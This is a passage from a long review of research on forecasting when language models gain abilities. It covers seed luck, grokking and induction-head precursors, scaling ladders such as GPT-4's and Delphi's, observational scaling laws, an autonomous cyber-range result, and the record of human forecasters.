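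An earlier workshop paper, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), found that extra layers mainly raised the chance that a run succeeded, while extra width mainly improved the runs that did. Averages can hide this difference. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, widening the models lowered the average score over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

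Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a continuous metric. The two groups remained, so the split did not come from all-or-nothing scoring.

The researchers couldn't afford to pretrain a large model dozens of times, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most copies scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still near 0% and the other at 25% (the level of guessing) or higher. Above 20%, every copy scored at about the level of guessing or better. Every copy of the 1.5B model did so at 10%.

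This is evidence that luck can matter in a real language model, but mainly when the model is relearning an answer format. All 80 copies started with the same pretrained lower layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much separate pretraining runs would differ.

An invented example shows how such luck would affect a forecast. Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed runs 2%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score climbs steadily from about 10% to 72%. But a developer who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing the score jump once from 2% to 80% and stay there, and the jump could fall between any two adjacent sizes. In most other cases the scores go up and down.

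For a single run at the middle size, a forecast of the average score, 41%, would be wrong whether the run succeeded or failed. A better forecast would give the chance of success and the likely score if the run succeeds. Estimating that chance takes many runs, which developers can afford only for small models. Checking the forecast also takes more than one large run, since a 70% chance of success is compatible with either outcome.

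### Progress hidden inside a run

If luck affects each run, a forecaster may learn more by looking inside the run itself. The clearest evidence that a model can make progress before its scores improve comes from grokking, in which a model memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of all possible divisions modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The model got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

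Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during such a delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible additions modulo 113, and it began to generalize after about 10,000 passes through the data. They analysed the finished network's parameters and found that it places the numbers around circles and adds them by rotation, like adding hours on a clock face. It does this at five frequencies.

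They then looked back over the training run with two new measures: the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and the loss with only those five removed. Both showed steady progress before the jump. The network first memorized its examples, then built up the rotation method alongside the memorized answers, and finally lost the memorized answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in this last stage, when the rotation method was already in place.

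Those measures would have given a forecaster plenty of warning, but Nanda and colleagues could define them only after reverse-engineering a network that had already made the jump. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the method's origin to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network benefit from lucky starting values.

Grokking is also an imperfect model of pretraining. The networks in these experiments train on a small set of examples thousands of times, while language models train on most of their text only once or a few times. Lubana and colleagues therefore doubt that explanations of grokking based on memorization can account for emergence in language models.

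### Forecasting from an earlier component

Induction heads are a better example for language models, because researchers already know much about how they form. An induction head is an attention component that continues repeated text. If a document contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", the head finds the earlier name and raises the probability of "Curie". It relies on another component, the previous-token head, which gives each position information about the token before it. The position of the first "Curie" then records that "Marie" came before it, so the induction head can find it when "Marie" appears again.

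In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe uses the previous-token head to forecast when copying will appear. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and counted copying as learned when a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats at two checks in a row. All 30 learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

The forecast began when a score for the previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold. The runs crossed it in almost the same order as they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the training run. A rule based on training loss had the same rank correlation but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the rise was already under way.

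Without the precursor, someone who had seen earlier runs could have predicted step 6,525 every time and missed by at most 875 steps. Using the precursor narrowed the range to about 150 steps either way, and that range contained the actual step in all 15 runs Howe had set aside for testing.

Howe then set the rule in advance and tested it on new set-ups. The intervals were right in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But the fixed delay did not hold generally, since halving either the learning rate or the number of examples per step more than doubled the gap. Howe therefore replaced it with the proportional rule described earlier, in which the signal comes about 84% of the way to the ability.

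In the more important tests, Howe checked for false alarms by training models that could not learn to copy, either because the text contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer. The precursor gave no false alarms in these models. Howe then constructed a language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition. Previous-token heads formed for that reason instead, and the simple rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where the models could not learn to copy.

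Requiring both the previous-token head and slight early signs of copying removed those false alarms. In the same language, this combined signal gave a median warning of 1,900 steps over 10 seeds. Across all the experiments, the appropriate signal gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, although the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Results on grokking were less encouraging. On one set of arithmetic tasks, none of the signals Howe tried kept false alarms to 5%, because runs that never generalized showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jump.

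This is a single-author study of one well-understood ability in tiny models. Howe registered the predictions in a public code repository rather than with a third party. The method forecasts when an ability will appear within a training run, not how large a model must be to learn it. For most abilities that worry safety teams, nobody knows what the precursor would be.

### Evidence from larger language models

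The order in which induction heads form does carry over to models trained on ordinary text. Howe examined checkpoints from seven public model series in the Pythia and OLMo families, with up to about 1 billion parameters. In Pythia, the previous-token head was already well developed after 1.07 billion tokens, when copying gave an advantage of only 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint examined, the advantage was 9.7 nats. All five Pythia series jumped at about 2.1 billion tokens, and each configuration had only one run, so these runs can't be used to test whether the precursor predicts differences between seeds.

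Evidence for the quantization model is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured how the loss on about 10 million individual tokens changed across Pythia models with up to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss dropped abruptly at one model size for some tokens, but fell at several sizes for most. They interpret the latter pattern as many skills contributing to each prediction, but concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the abrupt drops could also be noise, since there was only one run per size.

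They also tried to find the quanta directly by grouping 10,000 predictions of a small Pythia model according to which parameters affected them. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while their theory predicts −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but isn't a precise test of it.

The largest model in the evidence on random seeds is the larger of the partly reset Qwen models, with 1.5 billion parameters. Okawa and colleagues partly reproduced their results with photographs of faces but warn against applying the results directly to large models. Lubana and colleagues leave the search for similar structures in Pythia to future work. None of these studies used its explanation to predict in advance the scale at which a large language model would gain an ability.

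## Scaling ladders: predicting large models from small ones

To predict how a large model will perform, developers usually train a scaling ladder, a series of smaller models built with the same recipe and increasing compute, and extrapolate from their results. Some of these forecasts span a much larger increase in compute than the fourfold increase covered by the emergence law. OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's programming performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But nearly all the successful forecasts of accuracy started from small models that could already do some of the task.

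### Compute to loss, then loss to accuracy

Most ladder forecasts have two steps. The forecaster first predicts the large model's loss from its training compute, or from its parameters and training tokens, using a formula like that of Hoffmann and colleagues. They then convert the predicted loss to accuracy, using a curve fitted to models already tested. The loss may be the ordinary pretraining loss or the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, which is closer to what the benchmark measures.

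The loss-to-accuracy curve is often S-shaped:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the floor, a is the height of the rise above the floor, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k is the steepness. In an invented example, a task has b = 0, a = 90%, L₀ = 0.60 and k = 20, and the predicted loss is always 0.05 nats too high.

| Large model | True loss (nats) | Predicted loss (nats) | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
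|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Middle of the rise | 0.60 | 0.65 | 45.0% | 24.2% |
| Near the ceiling | 0.30 | 0.35 | 89.8% | 89.4% |

The error in loss hardly matters before the rise or near the ceiling, but in the middle it cuts the forecast almost in half. The slope at the midpoint is a × k / 4, which here is 4.5 percentage points of accuracy per 0.01 nats of loss. A more sudden rise has a larger k, which magnifies errors in loss more.

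The loss-to-accuracy curve can also be wrong. If every small model in this example had a loss above 0.90, none would score more than about 0.2%, too little to locate the curve's midpoint. A forecaster who predicted exactly that the large model would reach 0.60 nats still could not tell whether its accuracy would be 5% or 45%.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes separate forecasts of loss and programming ability. To forecast loss, OpenAI fitted a power law with a constant term to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close.

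The programming forecast skipped the loss step and fitted success rates directly to compute:

−mean(ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the mean is over a group of HumanEval problems. The smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, so this was a real forecast.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The report gives no error figures for any group.

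The formula uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero, and OpenAI could not measure very low rates. It therefore restricted the fit to problems that every small model in it solved at least once, given many attempts. OpenAI made no forecast for the hardest problems, which small models were least likely to solve even once and which are the closest HumanEval has to an emergent ability.

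The mean logarithm of the pass rate also differs from the usual benchmark score. A model that solves each of two problems 9% of the time has the same mean logarithm as a model that solves one 1% of the time and the other 81% of the time, but their average success rates are 9% and 41%. So an accurate forecast of the mean logarithm can leave considerable uncertainty about how many problems the model will solve.

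OpenAI also reports a case where extending a clear trend in smaller models' scores would have given a forecast in the wrong direction. In the Hindsight Neglect task, models judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from a contest for finding tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

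### The ladders of 2024

In 2024, Gadre and colleagues built a testbed of 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted the loss of two of the largest runs from experiments that used 300 times less compute. One of these runs was a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the usual amount for its size. They also found that the logarithm of the average error rate across many downstream tasks fell in nearly a straight line as the loss improved.

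*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) also used a two-step forecast. Meta first related training compute to a normalized loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, then used an S-curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), by Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, tested the approach on the open OLMo models. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the compute needed for the target models. The forecasts came within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy on four tasks, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points.

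A prediction that is off by 2 points is accurate enough to help a developer plan a training run. However, the OLMo method works only for multiple-choice tests in which the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. It's less obvious which loss to use for a programming problem with many correct solutions, or for a mathematics problem where only the final number counts.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

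Apple researchers later argued that the loss step often does more harm than good. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed at 20, they fitted accuracy directly to compute:

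−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. On a four-option test, for example, 40% accuracy becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20%. Hu and colleagues used the same formula for repeated sampling, with compute in place of the number of parameters. It closely resembles OpenAI's formula for HumanEval.

If α is about 0.30, a tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. If a model has Q = 10%, one with ten times the compute would have 32%, and one with a hundred times would have 56%. A model with a tenth of the compute would have 1%, and one with a hundredth would have 0.01%. The formula describes steady improvement even among the smallest models, but an ordinary test would miss most of it.

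Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used it to predict the benchmark scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K.

Krajewski and colleagues also compared their direct fit with two-step forecasts, which predict loss and then use it to predict accuracy. The average error was 1.5 points for the direct fit, 4.4 points for a two-step forecast with a straight line from loss to accuracy, and 4.7 points with an S-curve. They attribute the difference to the second step amplifying errors in the predicted loss. That is plausible, but on average the two-step curves also fitted the smaller models less well, explaining 94% and 97% of the variation in accuracy, against 99% for the direct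 fit. Part of the difference may therefore come from a poor choice of curve.

The direct formula does not solve the problem of emergence. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They also found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. When they trained models only on C4, scores on programming and mathematics stayed at chance, so whether a ladder gives a usable trend can also depend on the training data.

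### Tasks without a simple trend

Much of this success depends on which tasks the forecaster includes. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' data and found that 18 of them (39%) closely fitted a linear trend. They sorted the other 28 into five categories.

| Category | What happens as pretraining loss improves |
|---|---|
| Inverse | Performance gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Performance changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
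| Noisy | Performance improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | Performance shows no clear relationship with loss |
| Breakthrough | Performance stays low and then rises along a curve that is hard to extrapolate |

Breakthrough scaling is the pattern usually called emergence, but the other categories also make forecasting harder. A smooth average over many tasks can hide all of them, because gains on some tasks offset flat or falling scores on others. This makes the average easier to forecast, but a safety team concerned about one ability would learn little from it.

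The trend for a task can also change with the text used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models pretrained on C4 with models pretrained on RedPajama. On HellaSwag, both groups followed the same trend when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared much better when it was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching between the two texts reversed which group looked better.

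This is a reason to be more cautious about the comparison of OpenLLaMA V1 and V2. Snell and colleagues measured both losses on C4, and different validation text might have changed the gap between the two versions' MMLU thresholds or even reversed their order.

Whether a task looks predictable also depends on experimental details. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of a second project on ten shared tasks, and highlighted three where the trends differed. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one project and followed a clean trend in the other, but the projects used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, appeared trendless in the second project only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Adding stronger or weaker models to a ladder could therefore make a seemingly trendless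 task predictable.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit a particular kind of curve in one collection of fairly small models, not the share of abilities that can be forecast. A task with breakthrough scaling might be predictable with another curve, and a task that fits a straight line among existing models might depart from it at larger scale. But the figure does show that forecasters can't assume a task follows a simple trend without checking.

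*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The paper argues that averaging the losses discards useful information and that no simple family of curves fits every task. Such a network can predict trends that a straight line can't fit, but its forecasts still rely on earlier accuracy measurements.

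### Better-tuned small models

Some of the irregularity may come from how the small models in a ladder are trained. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues argue that researchers often train these models badly. They studied hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million.

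With only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit reliably. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it became accurate. Reducing the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98%. By comparison, different ways of counting parameters made little difference.

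Small models need careful tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random combinations would therefore give about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. With so little tuning, the smallest models would tend to look worse than they should, and a curve fitted to the ladder would exaggerate how quickly loss improves with scale.

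This helps with predicting loss from compute, especially since a model with 4 million parameters can train in under an hour on one graphics processor. It does not improve predictions of accuracy from loss, because the experiments measured loss. Lourie and colleagues also warn that extrapolation compounds small errors even when the models are well tuned.

### When loss does predict ability

Lourie and colleagues rely on *LLMs on the Line* to connect loss with ability. In that paper, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints. When the training data stayed the same, model size, optimizer settings and how much text the model processed at once hardly affected the relationship between its loss on general text and its loss on test answers. Even switching between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently, made little difference.

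Changing the training data had a much larger effect. Two Mamba models trained on C4 had average losses of 3.61 and 3.70 on general text, and losses of 5.04 and 5.45 on the correct MMLU answers. Two others trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had nearly the same losses on general text, 3.63 and 3.72, but their losses on MMLU answers were only 2.14 and 3.26. A forecaster who learned the relationship between the two losses from the C4 models would have greatly overestimated the FineWeb-Edu models' losses on MMLU answers.

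This supports the use of ladders, because a ladder holds the training data fixed by design. It also explains why a good ladder can fail if the developer changes the data for the final run, perhaps by adding more mathematics. The relationship learned from the small models may then no longer apply.

However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy. Their curve described a Mamba model's loss on ARC Challenge well even though the model never scored above chance there. Holding the data fixed can therefore make the loss on test answers predictable without showing when the model will start answering correctly.

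### Why the Delphi ladder needed outside models

The accuracy forecasts from the 2024 ladders and from Krajewski and colleagues all needed models that had already begun to improve. Van Adrichem and colleagues classify the work of Gadre and colleagues, the Llama 3 and OLMo ladders, and Krajewski and colleagues' direct fits as methods that use only models above chance, which means they forecast how an ability will grow after it has appeared.

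OpenAI's HumanEval forecast is a borderline case. Every small model in the fit had solved every included problem at least once, but perhaps only after many attempts. On an ordinary test with one attempt per problem, some of those models might have scored zero. The forecast could therefore have predicted a rise that looked sudden on such a test, but it still depended on the small models solving the problems at least occasionally.

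The Delphi ladder is a clearer test of what happens without such successes. Will Held and the Marin community, an open AI research project, released the suite in 2026 (*About Delphi*, the model card for its largest model). According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), it has 81 small runs for fitting, each using at most 3.64 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and seven larger runs for testing the predictions. The largest run trained a 25-billion-parameter model with 10²³ FLOPs.

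Held and the Marin community registered their loss forecast in advance. Using runs with about 300 times less compute, they predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%. *Meta Models* (2026) reports an average error of 0.018 nats for the team's forecasts across all seven larger runs. For a loss between 2 and 3 nats, 0.2% is only 0.004 to 0.006 nats, so the forecast for the largest run was probably more accurate than the method usually is, if both figures refer to the same validation text.

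The method of fitting also mattered. *Meta Models* reports that a standard fit of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the small Delphi runs mispredicted the larger ones by 0.149 nats on average, more than the 0.1 nats that Snell and colleagues allowed for an entire threshold forecast. Correcting the formula with a general-purpose prediction model reduced the average error to 0.009 nats, though the error on the largest run was still 0.032 nats.

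Accuracy was harder to forecast. Held and the Marin community wanted to predict scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, but models below about 10²¹ FLOPs stayed near chance on these tests, and all 81 runs used for fitting were below that level. The small models did improve on continuous metrics, and the researchers could extend this trend to the large model. They used the log-probability of each option for multiple-choice questions, and the loss on the solutions in bits per byte for tests where the model has to write an answer.

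The researchers could not tell from the ladder what accuracy those values corresponded to, so they used a pool of models from outside the ladder to fit an S-curve relating the continuous metric to accuracy. They then applied the curve to Delphi's predicted values. The model card reports the error of the loss forecast but not of the GSM8K forecast.

This workaround was needed even though conditions were otherwise mostly favourable. The 81 models shared one recipe and one dataset, and their loss was predictable over a 300-fold range of compute. Even so, the small models provided too little information about where accuracy would begin to rise, so that information had to come from models that already had the ability.

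Borrowing the curve also assumes that a given value of the continuous metric corresponds to the same accuracy in Delphi as in the outside models. Those models may have seen more worked mathematics problems, or more text in the format of the test. If this made them more accurate at the same value of the metric, their curve would make the forecast for Delphi too high. *LLMs on the Line* does not settle whether this assumption holds, because it studies the relationship between two kinds of loss, not between loss and accuracy.

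Outside models were easy to find for GSM8K in 2026, but a developer forecasting an ability that no model yet has would have no curve from outside models to use.

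## Released models: trends across developers and the record of forecasts

Held and the Marin community used other developers' models to fill in the part of the accuracy curve that their own ladder lacked. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) bases the whole forecast on other developers' models. An observational scaling law uses the test scores of models that anyone can already download or query, so the forecaster doesn't have to train any.

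### How an observational scaling law works

Compute is a poor scale for comparing models from different developers, because some training recipes produce much more capable models with the same number of FLOPs. Ruan and colleagues instead describe each model by its scores on standard tests. They collected eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and HumanEval, and 77 pretrained models from 21 families.

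A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so a few numbers can summarize all eight scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. The first measures general ability, with the most weight on GSM8K and MMLU. The second reflects mathematical and programming ability, and the third mostly programming.

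The law has two parts. Within one family of models, each combined score S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ × log C + ν

Here θ and ν differ between families. Ten times more compute raised the general score by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but by only 0.17 in Pythia. The second part converts the three combined scores into accuracy on a harder task, and all the families share it:

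accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

σ is the standard S-curve, and the forecaster estimates the weights β and the constant α from models already tested on the task. (The full version also allows for a floor above zero.) To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert each model's predicted ability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

Pooling model families gives a forecaster dozens of points on one curve instead of the three to five that a single family usually provides, so a steep but smooth rise is less likely to look like a sudden jump.

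### Predictions for four "emergent" tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested the law on four BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. They fitted it to the weaker models, used it to predict the performance of the stronger ones, and compared its predictions with those from a curve based on training compute alone. The table gives the typical error on the stronger models, calculated from the published mean squared errors. The last column shows where a Llama 2 model at the compute limit for the weaker group falls on the fitted curve.

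| Task | Error using combined scores (points) | Error using compute (points) | Fitted accuracy at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 6 | 11 | 9% |
| Questions in Persian | 6 | 14 | 2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 | 16% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 | 18% |

The combined scores clearly predicted performance better than compute did. But the last column shows that on three of the four tasks, the fit included models that had already begun to improve. Ruan and colleagues describe the weaker models as only slightly above chance. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to cut the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value because the original group contained many models with nearly perfect scores. They also removed GSM8K from the combined scores for these tasks, since it tests much of the same arithmetic.

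The method forecast how a rise would continue after it had just begun. The forecast for Persian questions came closest to being made before the rise, since the fitted accuracy at the limit was only 2%, but even there some models in the group may have done better than a Llama 2 model with equal compute.

Part of the test was a real forecast, because Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They report that the curves accurately predicted these models' performance on the four tasks.

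They also predicted how well models perform as agents. On AgentBench, a collection of multi-step tasks, they held out the top tenth of models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and their forecasts were typically off by about 1.5 points. On a similar collection, AgentBoard, the forecast for GPT-4 was off by about 6 points. HumanEval had the most weight in both fits, which suggests that programming ability matters a lot for agents. Both forecasts were of averages over many tasks, which can hide jumps on single tasks.

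A model that doesn't exist yet has no benchmark scores to combine, so a forecaster has to predict them from the first part of the law, which holds only within a family trained by a stable recipe. Ruan and colleagues say that the method applies mainly to questions about what happens after pretraining. They also don't correct for test questions that leak into training data, and the study of 56 finetuned models showed that families differ in how much test-like material they train on.

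### How the relation changes over time

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask how long a relation between compute and accuracy holds. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and roughly 2,000 new ones of models released between 2022 and 2026. Most of the models had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a finished product.

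Researchers estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed, rather than the average score. This capability boundary is close to the best result a developer could expect with current methods. They fitted an S-curve to the boundary in one period, then checked whether about 98% of the next period's models still fell below it.

On four of the six benchmarks, the share below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the target. These four cover graduate-level science, broad knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. The main exception was MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, where newer models kept scoring above the old line. The share also drifted on a test of following instructions, but less.

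The 2-point standard is less strict than it sounds. A boundary that only 2% of new models should exceed would still count as stable if 4% exceeded it, twice the expected share. A boundary that ignored compute had an average calibration error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. Most of the periods were only about three months long, and the checks covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so they don't test extrapolation to larger models.

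In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose less, from 15% to 52%. Some of the increase is due to developers now pretraining small models on far more text. But a forecaster who had fitted a curve to early models and assumed that 13 billion parameters were too few for competition mathematics would have been badly wrong.

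Zhang, Jin and colleagues also tried reducing the six benchmarks to combined scores, as Ruan and colleagues had done. Three combined scores captured about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. This weakens the case for predicting a future model's whole profile from its compute, at least once post-training has altered that profile.

### The Zero Energy result

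The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to compromise. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range modelled on a small, weakly defended network, in April 2026. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route through it.

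In results published on December 1, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, with an estimated compute cost of $50.

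The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These conditions limit what the result implies about attacks on real companies. They matter less for forecasting, where the question is whether anyone expected such a change between one model and the next.

AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre titled its response to the development *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

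#### What the earlier trend implied

AISI had been tracking cyber ability by estimating each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months.

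From the institute's figure of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a year of progress would give about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. But in spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did nearly as well. Each of those tasks was estimated to take an expert at least eight hours. The trend had therefore proved too slow months before the Zero Energy result.

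AISI could also no longer measure how long a task the best models could manage, because the longest task in the set took 12 hours and the models failed too rarely. The earlier doubling time had looked stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, but new models then departed from it. AISI had warned that its curve was not a prediction and couldn't show when models would reach a particular threshold.

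Even a correct time horizon wouldn't have given a forecast for Zero Energy. The time-horizon tasks are self-contained, while a range requires a long attack across a whole network, and AISI doesn't use its ranges to estimate time horizons. Forecasting the result would have required knowing what horizon a model needs to get through a hardened network, and there were no successful models to estimate that from.

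#### Could the scoring explain the jump?

A run on the range counts as solved only if the model compromises the network, so all-or-nothing scoring could explain part of the jump. A modest gain in the reliability of each step could change the outcome of most runs, as with exact-match scoring of long answers, though the effect is weaker if the model can retry a failed step.

Chance alone is not a plausible explanation for the large improvement between the two models. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate above about 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its failures suggest a rate below about 22%.

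A test with many separate challenges gives a better idea of how much the models improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a security firm that evaluated the model with OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges on real systems (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). This is a large improvement for one release, but GPT-5.6 Sol clearly had some of the relevant ability already, which its score of zero on Zero Energy hid. The two tests measure different things, so these results can't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to solving the Zero Energy range.

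Gaps between releases probably contributed as well. Outsiders see a few finished models and none of the versions in between. In spring, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that large gains don't always need a new model release. More frequent tests of GPT-6 Astra during its development might have shown success rising from rare to reliable, perhaps over weeks.

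Ranges of intermediate difficulty can fill in some of the curve. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI compared two other strong models on three new ranges. They performed about equally well, and neither completed the hardest range. With a series of such tests, forecasters could see models advance from one level to the next, but they would still have to guess how far apart the levels are.

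Sharp scoring and gaps between releases could thus explain much of why the result looked so sudden. It still wasn't forecastable, because Zero Energy was new and had published results from only three models, all from one developer. Before GPT-6 Astra, its scores showed no upward trend to extrapolate.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

Human forecasters can combine trends, news and judgment, and their record shows whether this makes up for the weaknesses of fitted curves. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

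Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a separate survey, whose median forecasts were better. The table combines results from both.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% by the end of 2025 (survey median) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
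| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 62% by the end of 2025 (survey median) | 82% |
| Length of software task completed 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

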